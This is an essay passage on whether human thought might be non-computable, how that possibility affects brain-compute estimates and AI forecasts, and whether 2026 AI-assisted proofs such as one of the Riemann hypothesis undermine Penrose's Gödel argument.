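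If some thought is non-computable, there would be no compute estimate for the brain as a whole, although there could still be one for each task that doesn't require such thought. The effect on AI forecasts would depend on how many tasks require it. Hameroff's claim covers a great many, since he says in a comment under Brain Preservation Foundation's *Scott Aaronson On The Relevance Of Quantum Mechanics To Brain Preservation* that he and Penrose mean understanding in general, not only in mathematics. If they are right, compute estimates would be useless for predicting when AI could do most skilled work. But such a broad claim is also easier to test, because AI systems already do a lot of work that seems to require understanding.

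### A small chance that no computer is enough

Someone who thinks Penrose is almost certainly wrong might still give him a 1% chance. To see what this does to an estimate, suppose that there is a 99% chance that the brain needs exactly 10^15 FLOP/s, and consider different possibilities for the remaining 1%:

| The remaining 1% | Median | Average | Average of the exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP/s | 10^15 | 10^24 | 15.11, or 1.3 × 10^15 |
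| 10^43 FLOP/s | 10^15 | 10^41 | 15.28, or 1.9 × 10^15 |
| No finite number | 10^15 | Infinite | Infinite |

The ordinary average is a poor summary even when every possibility is finite. If a forecaster is 99% sure of 10^15, a 1% chance of 10^26 raises the average a billion-fold. Averaging the exponents solves that problem, but neither average works if there is any chance that no finite number is enough. A 1% chance of 10^26, or of no finite number being enough, does not change the median, which has half the probability on either side.

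The median changes only slightly with Carlsmith's more realistic probabilities. If each probability is spread evenly over the exponents in its range, his median is about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Giving "no finite number" a 1% probability, and scaling the others down by 1% to make room, raises the median to 2.3 × 10^15. The chance that 10^17 FLOP/s is enough falls from 75% to 74.25%.

Forecast dates work the same way. A 1% chance that computers will never match the brain makes the average date infinite but moves the median only a little. So it makes sense for forecasters to give a median, or the probability that AI will reach some ability by a certain year, which they can lower to reflect doubts about computability. Only someone who believes that thought is probably non-computable would have a median of "never".

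### Copying the brain and matching its performance

All of this assumes that a computer would have to reproduce whatever the brain does. Emulation does require that, but an AI system only has to perform the same tasks. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks it takes to bridge a river when the only bridge to study is made of steel. The number of bricks needed to do the job of all that steel would be enough, but a good brick bridge might need far fewer.

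Estimates for the retina show how large the difference can be. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated what it would take to detect edges and motion, two of the retina's main tasks:

10^6 nerve fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 calculations per detection = 10^9 calculations per second

Later researchers trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Scaled up to the whole retina, these networks would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times as much as the estimate based on detecting edges and motion. The comparison isn't exact, because the retina does more than those two tasks and the networks may be larger than necessary. But Carlsmith would be surprised if the retina's other functions accounted for such a large gap, and suggests that part of it comes from predicting spikes instead of performing the task.

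In his comment on the Aaronson interview, Hameroff advises people who want to simulate brains to start with a *Paramecium*. This is sensible advice for emulation. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm *C. elegans* in a wide range of situations, although it has only 302 neurons and biologists had published a map of their connections in 1986. But engineers did not need to simulate a worm before building today's AI systems. Tegmark (2000) pointed out that popular neural network models do not rely on quantum coherence and had already had some success with memory, learning and vision.

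The brain could use a lot of computation for something a computer can do with much less. If tubulin switches helped neurons time their spikes, for example, a program might get equally good timing from a short formula. The extra computation would delay AI only if it contributed something to performance that no method using less computation could provide.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano told Carlsmith that he expects the brain to perform at least some tasks almost as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. For those tasks, a program could not use much less compute than the brain, so an error in the brain estimate would carry over to the estimate for AI. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim. It is plausible for abilities that evolution had a long time to refine, such as vision or movement, but much less so for mathematics, which people have practised for only a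 few thousand years.

### Proofs by ordinary computers

Lucas and Penrose expected the human advantage to show in mathematics, but computers have now solved some of its most famous open problems. De Toffoli and Duede list the main results of 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations that describe flowing fluids. In October, it published hundreds of further solutions, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems.

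On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean long (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*) and also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day (Landymore 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

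These proofs do not conflict with Gödel's theorem. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A program could generate and check every possible list, so with unlimited time it would find every proof that exists. This is infeasible in practice, because an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10^2000 different texts of 1,000 characters.

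Mathematicians avoid this search by seeing which steps are worth trying, which is a large part of what people mean by mathematical insight. The software behind the new proofs must also have narrowed the search enormously, and it did so with algorithms running on ordinary chips. This is strong evidence that finding deep proofs doesn't require non-computable physics.

The Riemann proof also settles Koellner's example of a system whose consistency nobody could judge, Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. Mathematicians now know that it is consistent from a proof that a computer helped to find, not from seeing that the axioms were sound.

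### What defenders of non-computable insight can say

A defender could say that the insight came from people, since Alpöge directed the work on the Riemann hypothesis and Claude had learned from human mathematics. A proof that a model found without guidance would be stronger evidence. But the models could not have copied proofs that nobody had written, and with hundreds of results in a single month, people are unlikely to have supplied the essential idea each time. The source of a system's ability also matters little to a forecaster. Even if human insight is non-computable, computers can do the same work if programs can learn it from the written results of that insight.

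Penrose has a better reply, which is that Lean works within fixed rules that people chose and still can't prove the Gödel sentence of those rules. His argument concerns the ability to recognise that a set of rules is sound, and no proof within the rules can refute it. But Lean's history does not suggest that people are remarkably good at this. Aaronson notes that past bugs in its kernel, the part that checks proofs, allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Lean's programmers evidently missed these bugs when they wrote the code.

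De Toffoli and Duede object that the AI results are not proofs in the fullest sense, because people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's similar view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

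This is a serious point about the value of the results, but it doesn't show that finding them required anything non-computable. If computers could prove theorems but never explain them, that would be a gap in performance. The length of the Riemann proof is weak evidence of such a gap. It would fill about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, while a mathematician who had worked on the problem for over a decade released his own proof in fewer than 1,000. But Alpöge admitted that he had let the longer proof grow for fun, and he suspects that most of it is unnecessary. A better test would be to ask AI systems to explain a proof to mathematicians and see whether the mathematicians could then use its ideas.

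The proofs are also weak evidence about how much computing power the brain needs. They show that a finite amount was enough for these problems, but not that 10^15 FLOP/s was enough, since AI companies can use vastly more than that. Carlsmith wanted his estimate to cover tasks such as getting a perfect score in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics exam for undergraduates, within six hours. The Riemann hypothesis is much harder than any Putnam problem, but Alpöge and Claude had no such time limit.

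In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. If he is right, little intellectual work is left that could require non-computable insight. Someone who gave Penrose a 1% chance of being right before 2026 should now give a lower chance to the version of his claim that affects forecasts.

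### Consciousness without a difference in performance

The new proofs do not bear on the question of consciousness. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, published in *Nature*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) accept that language models can imitate thought and feeling very well, but argue that intelligence alone is not enough for experience. This view does not require a quantum theory of the brain. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) considers consciousness more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Even if he is right, compute estimates would still hold, because they concern only performance.

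Penrose could similarly accept that computers find proofs as well as people do but maintain that they do so without awareness. He would then have to give up his earlier view that no computer could even pass for conscious. His 2024 talk, which FQxI posted, does not address these proofs because it came before all of them.

He would also lose the Gödel argument, his main reason for thinking that consciousness is non-computable. If an unconscious computer can do everything mathematicians do, then what mathematicians achieve is no evidence that consciousness goes beyond computation. Aaronson raised this problem in his interview with the Brain Preservation Foundation. He thinks a machine could behave just like a person who "sees" that a formal system is consistent, so the argument can appeal only to the inner experience of seeing it. He asks why an argument from inner experience needs Gödel's theorem,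 when falling in love or tasting strawberries would do just as well.
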